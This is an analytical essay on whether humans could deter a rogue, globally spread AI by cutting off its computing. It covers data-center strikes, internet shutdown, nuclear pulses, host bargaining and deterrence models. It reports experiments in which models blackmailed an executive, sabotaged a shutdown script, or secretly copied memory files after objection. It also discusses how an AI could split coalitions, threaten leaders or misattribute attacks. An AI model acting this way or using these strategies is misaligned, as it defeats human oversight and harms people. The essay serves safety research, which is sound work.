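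The Gulf attacks are good evidence that people can find and damage data centers with ordinary weapons. They are weaker evidence about threats against an AI, because Iran was threatening other people's property. A government that bombs its own country's data centers loses the buildings, the chips and every service that runs there. It would also have to hit sites in other countries, or persuade those countries to act. Vermeer excluded strikes on power and computing facilities from his analysis because they seemed hard to scale globally.

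Strikes on data centers also make it harder to bargain. People who disconnect a data center can offer to reconnect it once the AI complies, but if they destroy the building, they have nothing left to return and the AI has less reason to hold back. Threatening a strike might therefore work for longer than carrying one out.

### Shutting down the internet

An AI with copies in many countries might use the internet to coordinate them and make more. Shutting down the internet could interrupt both activities without anyone having to find each copy. Vermeer considered three ways to shut it down and found serious obstacles to each.

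One approach is to stop networks from exchanging the routing information that directs data to its destination. Routing is highly decentralized, so the US government would need near-simultaneous control over nearly all of the large companies that form the internet's backbone. There is no published list of these companies, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect a disruption on this scale and might reverse it automatically. The AI might also find other routes through smaller networks it already controlled.

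Vermeer thinks the domain name system, which turns readable names into the numerical addresses that computers use, may be an easier target. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the root records, so if the root servers were shut down, most lookups would fail only after about a day. The larger problem is that names exist mainly for human convenience. An AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on, while people's websites and services stopped working.

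Physically disconnecting cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet, would be harder to get around. Submarine cables reportedly carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents, and more than 600 are in use or planned. There are more than a thousand exchange points, but traffic is concentrated in a few of them. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20, along with key groups of cables, could disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites, domestic connections and private networks would still carry some data. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible on any useful timescale, partly because it would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement.

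Slowing the AI down might be enough for some purposes. Losing the cables would hinder an AI that has to move large amounts of data between continents more than one that can send short messages by satellite. But Vermeer points out that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would still have power and computers, and people would have to organize the search for them without the internet.

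This is a poor trade for people bargaining with an AI. They would give up a system they use to run finance, industrial controls, traffic, public safety and the military, while the AI would lose some of its ability to spread and coordinate. A shutdown might still be worthwhile to stop an attack already under way, when each hour of delay helps, but it would be hard to sustain for weeks while waiting for the AI to back down.

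### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Some people have suggested using one as a last resort against an AI, because it could disable electronics across a huge area within moments. Vermeer argues that this would be viable only if four assumptions hold.

The pulse would have to do enough damage. At its benchmark peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, it would create about 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, which could permanently damage small components connected to the antenna. Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and masonry and concrete give less but still significant protection. The materials and design of large data centers may shield them particularly well, and many modern devices have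 some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks there is no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do short of setting one off. He adds that it might cut off the AI's electricity by wrecking transmission equipment, even if the chips survived.

People would also need enough suitable weapons. A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometers, but only about 100,000 of them would get more than 75 percent of the pulse's peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Dividing the country's area of about 8 million square kilometers by 100,000 gives a similar figure of 80, assuming no overlap. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere also needs time to recover between detonations, and nobody knows how long. Aiming only at known data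 centers would take fewer weapons, but if people know where the AI is, they can probably cut its power instead.

The third assumption is that the pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover while people struggled without electricity, computers or telephones. The last assumption is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate. Without advance warning and a credible explanation, American nuclear explosions over their territory would look like the start of a nuclear war.

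Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the attack had to be global. If people can identify specific targets, he thinks options with less collateral damage, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region, would probably be better.

### How discouraging is Vermeer's conclusion?

Vermeer's remaining option is to use AI tools against the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves across the internet and use up computing power that the rogue AI needed, while others would find and delete its copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but still highly speculative. A tool independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control, and a strictly limited one might lose. But its operators could give it whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI might have to take whatever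 computers it could find.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably offer no reliable solution to an AI that has already spread around the world. He told Vox that people tend to present "wild options" as if they were viable. He recommends planning with other countries and companies before a crisis to allow faster local and national responses, but he considers prevention even more important. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated committee of senior US officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

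People's prospects are somewhat better against an AI that still depends on them. Vermeer assumes a system that is, or soon will be, globally distributed, and says the kind of AI that might pose such a threat can survive without human maintainers. An AI that needs technicians, fuel deliveries and a few very large buildings is much more exposed to the local measures he left out. His paper mostly shows how bad the remaining options become if people wait until those measures no longer work against it.

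### What a shutdown would cost people

Accidental outages give some idea of what people would lose by cutting off computing. On November 12, 2026, a defective fix disabled much of the network equipment behind Microsoft's email service. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the affected gateway servers stopped responding. Hinton (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* that customers were affected for 23 hours and 50 minutes, and that Microsoft found no sign of an attack. The failure also disrupted Teams and SharePoint, which companies use for meetings and documents. Owens (2026) adds in *Microsoft email, teams goes out globally* that business users lost access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

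Estimates of the insured losses vary widely. The risk analysis company CyberCube thought they would most likely be under $100 million, with a conservative upper bound of $350 million (*Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*, Actuarial Post). *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects higher figures from across the industry, and *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) gives a range of $100 million to $1 billion.

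The full cost was probably much larger than the estimates. Insurance policies of this kind often pay nothing for the first 8 or 12 hours, and Hinton explains that a company also has to prove it lost income. Many affected organizations presumably had no such insurance. The estimates also leave out harm other than lost income, such as a missed medical appointment.

As a rough illustration, suppose a deliberate cut-off caused insured losses of between $100 million and $1 billion a day. At that rate, a month would cost $3 billion to $30 billion. The actual total could easily be higher or lower. Daily losses could rise as the outage continues, because people can catch up on a day's missed email, but a business that goes a month without taking payments may close. Losses could also fall as people switch to other providers, unless the cut-off has disabled those too.

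The harm from a cut-off depends partly on what else runs in the same data centers. Kahn (2026) reported that the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers interrupted banking and payments, which had nothing to do with the fighting. Cutting off only a particular AI model would leave those services running, but it would still affect everyone who uses that model at work. The Microsoft figures can't be used to estimate that effect, because they combine the loss of Copilot with the loss of email. Companies would lose less if they had kept staff who can do the work without AI, and backup arrangements for essential services would reduce the harm to everyone else.

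### Why an expensive threat is harder to believe

Even a month-long shutdown costing a billion dollars a day would be well worth it if it prevented a million deaths, but it might not prevent them. If people facing an ultimatum cut off the AI and it can still attack, they suffer both the shutdown and the deaths. If they give in, they may avoid both, at least for a while. An AI judging whether people are bluffing will therefore compare what they would lose by cutting it off with what they would lose by giving in.

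Suppose, purely for illustration, that the threatened attack would cost people 100 units and that giving in would cost them 40, including any further demands that followed. A cut-off costs them C and leaves a probability q that the AI can still attack. If the AI will attack whenever it can after a cut-off, people do better to cut it off than to give in when

C + 100q < 40.

Disconnecting a few sites might do 2 units of harm and leave a 20 percent chance of an attack that would do 100. The expected total is 22 units, so people have good reason to disconnect them. If the AI has copies elsewhere and the same cut leaves a 50 percent chance of an attack, the total rises to 52 and giving in looks better. A global shutdown that does 50 units of harm isn't worth it even if it is certain to work.

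An AI that has spread to many places therefore weakens people's threat to cut off its supply in two ways. The less disruptive cut-offs become less likely to stop it, and the ones that might stop it become too disruptive for people to want to use. In the earlier example, the AI needed to be at least 77 percent sure that people would give in for its own threat to be worth making. It would be unlikely to be that sure if an operator could stop the attack by disconnecting one building, but it could be if the only remaining option were to shut down the internet.

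Whether cutting off the supply is worthwhile depends heavily on how bad giving in would be. If people expect the AI to kill them anyway once it has what it wants, giving in is at least as bad as the attack, and almost any cut-off with a reasonable chance of success becomes worthwhile. The AI's ultimatum therefore also needs a believable assurance that it will spare people who give in.

Automating the shutdown would make a threat that is damaging to carry out more believable, but it would also make false alarms more damaging. The Microsoft outage began with a faulty repair, and an automatic cut-off with a similar defect could shut down far more than email. Operators might respond by setting the trigger threshold so high that the system missed a real attack.

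Smaller cuts avoid some of this difficulty. Operators could disconnect one site for a few hours, check which services failed, and reconnect it. If they did this regularly, an AI would have less reason to doubt that they could do it or that they were willing to accept the consequences. Each test would also give the AI information about how the switches work and how long people take to use them.

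## Who holds the switch, and would they agree to use it?

An AI that runs in many places will stop only if everyone who hosts a large enough copy of it agrees to act, which becomes less likely as the number of hosts grows. Suppose each host has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a cut-off and decides independently. Five hosts would all agree about 59 percent of the time, and 32 hosts only about 3 percent. These figures are illustrative, since real hosts would influence each other.

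### Who controls an AI's supplies?

Cloud companies have the most direct control over existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. Either developer might need those companies to turn off the machines if it lost control of a model.

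Five companies are few enough to coordinate quickly. But the other 29 percent of the computing would keep running, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers. An AI that lost its usual machines would have many others it could run on.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips made up about 65.5 percent of the AI computing capacity that major suppliers shipped in late 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, chiefly TSMC, to make them. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Supply chain sources think TSMC is asserting its bargaining power increasingly openly, according to Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's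 hand* (2026). TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

These companies are the clearest chokepoints, but if they refused to supply the AI, the harm to it would be slow because its existing chips could last for years. They also don't always decide who gets their products. Tech Policy Press uses ASML to show that Washington often decides who can get critical technology, even when a foreign company makes it.

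A chokepoint can weaken quickly if buyers have an alternative. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and SamMobile (2026) reports that SK Hynix had 50 percent of that market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 33 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. If only one of these companies stopped selling, its customers might switch to the other.

A utility can quickly disconnect a data center, but only in its own area, so cutting power to an AI running in data centers across many areas would require many utilities to act. Each would also need a legal basis, which the Texas curtailment rule provides only during a power shortage.

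Governments can give orders to companies in their territory, and the American and Chinese governments matter far more than the rest. As of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI. Only 32 countries host data centers suited to advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none. If an AI threatened people in one of those 150 countries, their government would have no such data centers to switch off in return.

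### Why competing hosts lose their leverage

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a proof that an AI's dependence on its suppliers does little for them if they compete with each other. Suppose several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, and the AI chooses the one that asks for the least in return. If the winner gets more than it would have had without a deal, a losing group can ask for slightly less and win instead. The groups therefore lower their demands until the winner is no better off than without a deal. This happens however badly the AI needs the supply.

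Suppose two countries each had 50 units of wealth before the AI existed, and either can host all the computers the AI needs. With a host, the AI can produce 100 units and pay the host out of them. A country without a deal ends up with 30 units because the AI attacks it or takes some of its resources.

| Outcome | Country A | Country B | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country makes a deal | 30 | 30 | 0 |
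| The countries compete and A wins | Just over 30 | 30 | Just under 100 |
| The countries bargain together | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| The AI makes a side deal with A | 70 | 30 | 60 |

If the countries compete, A might ask for enough to get back to 50. B can undercut A by asking for only enough to reach 49, A can reply with 48, and so on until the winner has barely more than 30. The AI then keeps almost everything it produces, even though it would have nothing without a host.

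This can happen even if the countries aren't identical. If B would have 40 units without a deal, A can win by asking for slightly less than 40. A does better than in the earlier case, but both countries are still worse off than they were before the AI.

If the countries form a coalition and bargain together, the AI has no other country to deal with. Suppose the coalition and the AI each take half of the 100 units. Each country then gets 25, which brings its total to 55, so both countries are better off than before the AI.

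The coalition is fragile, though. The AI could offer A 40 units to host it alone. A would then have 70 instead of 55, the AI would keep 60 instead of 50, and B would be back at 30. The AI could raise its offer to almost 50 and still keep more than 50, so A could gain as much as 25 by defecting. A will stay in the coalition only if it expects a penalty larger than that gain, such as the loss of its trade with B, or doubts that the AI will deliver what it offered.

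Much of this depends on the AI needing only one host. If it needed the computers in both countries, neither could undercut the other, and each could block a deal. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing would find it very hard to do without the United States, while one that needs only a small fraction could choose among dozens of countries.

Even a successful coalition doesn't necessarily help everyone, because only those who control the chokepoint have leverage. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 percent independent of humans, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. To do the same, everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal about people by the time it is half independent. The gap is this large because Mohseni assumes that the rest of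 the population has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. With the small group's figures, the rest wouldn't need the AI to care about people at the halfway point.

The example still describes a plausible danger. If the American and Chinese governments jointly controlled an AI's computers, they could make a deal that protected only their own citizens. They might also refuse to shut the AI down to save another country, because they would suffer most of the harm from a shutdown and get little of the benefit.

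### Side deals with states and leaders

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, described several ways an AI could try to prevent a coalition from forming. The first is to offer technology to countries that are behind in AI. A misbehaving AI could approach North Korea, Russia or China and promise to help it catch up in return for server farms, workers and robots under the AI's control. Shulman acknowledged that trust would be a problem, but thought the AI could hand over some things whose immediate benefits the government could check. It could also warn that a rival might accept if the government refused.

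The AI could combine such offers with threats. It might promise not to attack a country that cooperates, which would give each government a reason to settle early and leave the others exposed. It might also threaten to kill individual leaders. A president facing immediate death might give in even if the country were willing to resist at great cost.

Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, an analogy he credited to an OpenAI employee. The conquistadors' weapons let them win local battles, but they were too outnumbered to defeat the whole empire in a direct fight. They won by allying with groups that already resented Aztec rule, and these groups supplied the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew it. The Spanish later subjugated their allies too.

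Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He could imagine an AI getting a server farm by posing as a human group, but he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse an open deal. Shulman agreed that one might hope so, but said the AI could make many arguments, including that it did not want to harm humanity and would treat its partners better afterwards.

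Modern governments have one advantage over the groups that joined the Spanish against the Aztecs, because they know how that alliance ended. But this helps only if they fear the AI more than they fear each other. Those groups already had a powerful enemy nearby, and a government that expects to lose an AI race to its rival may see itself in the same position.

Patel's doubt is more convincing for some countries than others, partly because they differ in what they could offer an AI. North Korea has land and workers, but it would struggle to get advanced chips from a supply chain that the United States and its partners largely control. China has far more computing and its own chip supplier, Huawei, although Huawei provided only about 3 percent of the capacity in Voronoi's count. An AI that needs a lot of computing would have few attractive partners if both the United States and China refused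 to work with it, though one that needs very little could still manage with a poorer host.

### How American officials might respond

The RAND exercise on rogue AI agents gives some idea of how a government might see this problem in a crisis. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the others were analysts. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president.

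The participants first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

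The participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that might include China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

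This suggests that an AI could gain a lot by making an attack look like the work of a rival government. It wouldn't need to fool anyone for long. If the United States had already mobilized its forces by the time it identified the AI as the attacker, China might not believe a request for help.

Participants favored strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Both responses made sense whoever was behind an attack, so a government could begin a limited cut-off before it knew who was responsible.

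A larger shutdown seemed much harder to carry out. In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the affected machines but thought the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems to turn off first, or how to coordinate with the companies, some of them abroad, that had built and deployed those systems.

The exercise is better evidence about American confusion than about international cooperation. Everyone played a US official, so it can't show whether China or the cloud companies would have agreed to help. The AI agents also made no offers, so nobody had to turn down a tempting side deal.

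### How to make joint action more likely

Participants in every run thought it would help to have a back channel with China for discussing rogue AI before a crisis. The two governments could use it to agree on what evidence would show that an AI was responsible, and to promise to report any private offer from an AI. In the two-country example, the side deal was attractive partly because B had no chance to respond before A accepted it.

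Host countries would be more likely to cooperate if other countries shared the cost. A country that shuts down its data centers bears the cost, while countries without any are protected for free. Those countries could promise to compensate the host. A coalition could also agree to restrict trade with any member that makes a separate deal with the AI, as long as the penalty is larger than what the AI is likely to offer.

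Clear legal authority would help within each country. A cloud company might hesitate to disconnect thousands of paying customers because of an uncertain warning, especially if those customers could sue. A law could state who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, and protect companies that obey. It could also let any of several officials give the order, so that an AI couldn't prevent a shutdown by threatening one of them. But each additional official could also order a shutdown by mistake or for political reasons.

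An agreement that requires every member's consent before a cut-off would give the AI more people to threaten or win over. Members could instead let each country disconnect its own sites immediately, but require joint consent before anyone reconnects them or makes a deal with the AI.

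## Would an AI be deterred by the loss of its computers?

Even if every host agreed to disconnect an AI, the threat would deter it only if it minded losing its computers. An AI could lose several things when disconnected, and it might care about some far more than others.

A running instance is one copy of an AI model working on a particular task. The stored weights are the numbers the model learned in training, kept in a file that anyone with suitable chips can use to start new instances. Computing capacity is all the chips and electricity the AI can use. The AI also has some chance of achieving its goal, and that chance may or may not depend on its running instances, stored weights and computing capacity.

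| What the AI could lose | If people disconnect every site | If people destroy every site |
|---|---|---|
| Running instances | They stop, and unsaved work disappears | The same |
| Stored weights | They stay on disk | They survive only in backups elsewhere |
| Computing capacity | None until someone reconnects it | None until someone builds more |
| Prospect of achieving its goal | Depends on the goal and the length of the outage | Usually worse than after a disconnection |

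A person who dies loses body, memory and most future influence at once, so theories of deterrence about people rarely need to treat these losses separately. In an ordinary cut-off of computing or electricity, an AI mainly loses computing capacity.

### Indifference to instances

Shulman told Patel that mutual destruction might deter a rogue AI less than it deters people. Developers constantly create and destroy instances during training. An AI that cared greatly about the survival of each instance would have trouble going along with this, so the AIs that emerge from training probably don't have that concern. An AI without that concern might accept a war that destroyed nearly all its instances, as long as some copies survived with the means to rebuild. Patel compared the instances to worker ants, which readily die to save their queen.

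This argument is weakest on how the AI would rebuild. Shulman imagined a "seed", a set of facilities that could rebuild an industrial economy, and called it a very extreme technological demand. With current technology the seed would have to be very large, and a smaller one would need technology that the AI had not yet developed. Until it had a seed, an AI that started a mutually destructive war might keep its weights but would have little hardware left to run them on.

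An AI could therefore be indifferent to losing any one instance and still care about losing computing capacity. An AI with 100,000 running instances may not care which of them stops, much as a delivery company may not care which of its vans breaks down, but the company would still go to some trouble to avoid losing the whole fleet. The long-term goals that AI Impacts described would give an AI a similar reason to protect its computers.

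Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper on US defense planning, that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh potential losses and change its behavior to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable, self-preserving AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives, and that the threat of retaliation cannot coerce it.

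This argument is convincing for penalties such as economic sanctions and legal liability, which an AI may have no reason to care about. It is less convincing for the loss of computers. An AI that tries to preserve itself has something to lose, and if it can plan an ultimatum, it can presumably consider how people might respond. Generous and colleagues also say that the usual forms of leverage may fail once the AI can replicate and secure its own computing or energy. People would then have little left to threaten it with, so the warning applies less to an AI that still depends on them.

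### Four kinds of AI

How much a cut-off deters an AI depends on what it wants and what it expects to happen if it behaves. Suppose it cares only about the probability that its goal comes about. Call this probability H if it holds back, W if it attacks and keeps its computers, and L if it attacks and loses them. If people would cut it off after an attack with probability x, the AI does better to hold back when

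x > (W − H) / (W − L).

The numbers below are invented, but they show how far the answer can move.

| Case | H | W | L | A cut-off deters if it is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long-term goal that only this AI pursues | 30% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| A goal that other surviving AIs share | 30% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| A goal it can complete before the power fails | 30% | 60% | 60% | No cut-off deters it |
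| An AI that expects people to replace it anyway | 5% | 60% | 0% | 92% |

An AI with a long-term goal of its own has the most to lose, because nobody else will achieve that goal for it. Rival AIs also strengthen deterrence. Shulman pointed out that a ruinous fight leaves both sides worse off relative to bystanders, and an AI that lost its computers could no longer compete with systems that have other goals. Deterrence weakens if the AI thinks it could recover, for example by running on salvaged chips as Byrnes imagines, because L is then above zero.

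When other AIs share the goal, the one that attacks can treat itself as expendable. If its attack weakened people enough to raise the others' chances of achieving the goal above 30 percent, no threat against this AI alone would deter it. People could threaten to shut down the related systems too, but they would lose more by carrying out that threat, and it would give AIs that had done nothing wrong a reason to join the attack.

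In the third case, deterrence depends on whether the AI can achieve its goal before people cut off its computers. An AI that only wanted to publish a secret document would need a few seconds, and backup generators can keep a data center running for hours. Losing its computers afterwards would be little punishment, because it would no longer need them. Goals that require holding on to something are harder to finish in time. For instance, an AI that wants to control the world's chip factories has to keep them running after it seizes them. People gain some protection by cutting off the computers faster, or by making irreversible decisions take longer than a cut-off does.

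Schelling's point that threats need assurances applies to an AI that expects people to replace it anyway. Shulman suggested that some AIs might attempt a takeover before a later generation displaced them. According to the table, people could deter such an AI only by convincing it that a cut-off was more than 92 percent likely. This is awkward for AI companies because they routinely replace old models.

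An AI's attitude to risk also affects how easily it can be deterred. If its goal is all or nothing, its best plan is the one most likely to succeed. But many goals can be partly achieved. Suppose an AI can keep 30 units of resources for certain, or attack with an even chance of ending up with 100 or nothing. Attacking yields more on average, 50 units. But if the AI values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, holding back is worth about 5.5 and attacking is worth 5. A cautious AI of this sort is easier to deter than one that has no use for anything short of a vast amount.

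Patience makes an AI harder to deter in some ways and easier in others. If an AI discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a ten-year outage destroys about 65 percent of the value of its goal. At 0.1 percent a year, the same outage destroys only 1 percent. A very patient AI might therefore accept a long suspension if it was confident that someone would restart it, though it would also lose little by waiting for a safer moment to attack. The threat of an immediate power cut works better against an impatient AI, but such an AI might ignore the prospect of its chips wearing out in seven years, so a permanent loss of chipmaking would matter more to a patient one.

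### What models do when they face replacement

Several groups have tested how current models respond to the prospect of shutdown. The best-known experiments are in *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of email assistant at a fictional company, with the goal of serving American interests. Each model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that day with a system that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Other emails suggested that persuasion had failed and that the board was out of reach, which left blackmail as the obvious way to stop the replacement.

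Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 15 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The researchers then changed the scenario to find out what had prompted the blackmail. In one version, they gave the model no goal and said its replacement would have the same priorities as the old system. GPT-4.1 almost entirely stopped blackmailing, as one would expect if the threat to its goal had prompted the blackmail more than the replacement itself. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs.

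It is unclear why. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others doubted the description of the new system or assumed that the company would be worse off without them. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes. In a separate scenario, the researchers guaranteed that the model would keep running but gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. All 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time, so a threat to the goal was enough to cause leaks even without a threat to the model. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither kind of threat.

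These experiments are better evidence about provocation than about deterrence. The executive was going to shut the model down however well it behaved, which makes this the fourth case in the table. The high rates of blackmail suggest that an unconditional shutdown can give a model a reason to attack. To test deterrence, researchers would have to promise the model that it would keep running unless it attacked, and see whether it attacked anyway.

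The scenarios were also highly contrived. The researchers closed off the harmless options and placed the useful facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. No model could have killed large numbers of people or run the world afterwards, so their choices are poor evidence of how an AI would judge a gamble on that scale. The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in one, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being evaluated. A model's stated belief may not be its actual one, but this pattern suggests that some tests understate the problem.

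In a simpler test, the safety group Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Some models sabotaged the script. Critics suggested that the models were only trying to reconcile conflicting instructions. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade then made it clearer that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Most models resisted less but did not stop completely, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time.

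### Newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. The company now thinks the blackmail came mainly from the first stage of training, and that later safety training failed to remove it because that training was almost entirely ordinary chat. In one experiment, training a model on examples of good behavior in similar scenarios reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Rewriting the examples to include the reasons for behaving well reduced it to 3 percent.

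A score of zero is less reassuring if the model recognizes the test. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from these scenarios because the model's responses so often mentioned that it was being tested. In a later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. That is still far below Opus 4's 96 percent, so the training seems to have changed more than the model's ability to recognize a test.

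*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which reports that result, also describes a search for new failures in 2026 models. In one simulation, an operator told a Gemini agent to finish its work before a shutdown, and its instructions were to comply gracefully. The agent first copied its memory files to a public site, with a visible request for readers to save them. When the operator objected, it removed the request and secretly made another copy. It seems to have acted to protect its accumulated memories, which stored weights would not preserve. But the researchers found this case by searching for bad behavior, so it gives little idea of how often a model would do the same.

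Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a less dramatic test. They showed each model the performance scores of two AI systems and asked whether to replace the older one. The model answered once as the older system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. They counted a scenario as showing self-preservation if the model rejected the upgrade as the older system but recommended it as the replacement. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 Chat did so in 61.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5 percent.

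One version of the model Qwen3 gave self-preserving answers 33.2 percent of the time, but the rate changed with the wording of the question. It fell to 16.7 percent when the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and rose to 38.9 percent when they mentioned a competitor. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also cites experiments in which models acted to preserve another model. If future AIs treat related systems as continuations of themselves, threatening to shut down only one of them will deter it less.

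None of this establishes that models want to survive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* cautions that choosing to keep a system running in its test does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive. A low score is also ambiguous. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including weaker ones, so its low score may simply reflect deference.

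Training can also teach a model to treat its continued operation as worth protecting. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were deliberately trained this way. They learned to argue against shutdown by citing unfinished work and the context and working relationships they would lose. This shows that indifference to losing instances is not inevitable, and that people may have some choice over what an AI minds losing. It doesn't refute Shulman, who was describing what ordinary training tends to select.

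### Turning destruction into suspension

Developers can also make shutdown less permanent by keeping a model's weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

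Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it. In a retirement interview, the model said it was at peace with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. Anthropic warns that the interview's context can bias such answers.

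A promise like this could make holding back more attractive to an AI that expects to be replaced. Suppose it raises H in the fourth case from 5 to 15 percent, because someone might run the model again. To deter an attack, a cut-off then needs to be only 75 percent likely, down from 92. But if people would also keep the weights of an AI that attacked, and this gave it a 10 percent chance after a cut-off, the threshold would rise back to 90 percent. Preservation therefore helps deterrence mainly when an AI would lose it by attacking. Deleting the weights works as a penalty only if people can find every surviving copy.

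Safety is another reason for such an exception. Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a company that discovers extremely dangerous abilities in a model it has already released. Keeping the weights might be reckless, since someone could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* finds this concern fairly compelling and adds that an AI would be more likely to believe a promise with safety exceptions than an absolute one. Häggström also objects to the whole approach, because he thinks a company that has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its AI should never have deployed that AI. This is a good argument against building such a system, but it is less useful to people who already have one.

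An AI may not regard the storage of its weights as survival. Meditations on Digital Minds compares the weights to a person's DNA. If future scientists used someone's DNA to create happy people with the same genes, that person would have no reason to expect to wake up as one of them. An AI that identified with its current conversation, or with the machine it was running on, could reason the same way about its weights.

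This objection matters less for an AI that cares mainly about its goal. It only needs to know whether a restarted copy would pursue the same goal and have the resources to achieve it. Anthropic's existing promise to keep the weights gives such an AI little assurance, because stored weights achieve nothing unless someone runs them, and Anthropic has not promised to run every retired model. The promise is also reliable only for as long as the company is sure to exist, which could be a short time to an AI patient enough to wait for a restart.

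## When each side can ruin the other, who gives way?

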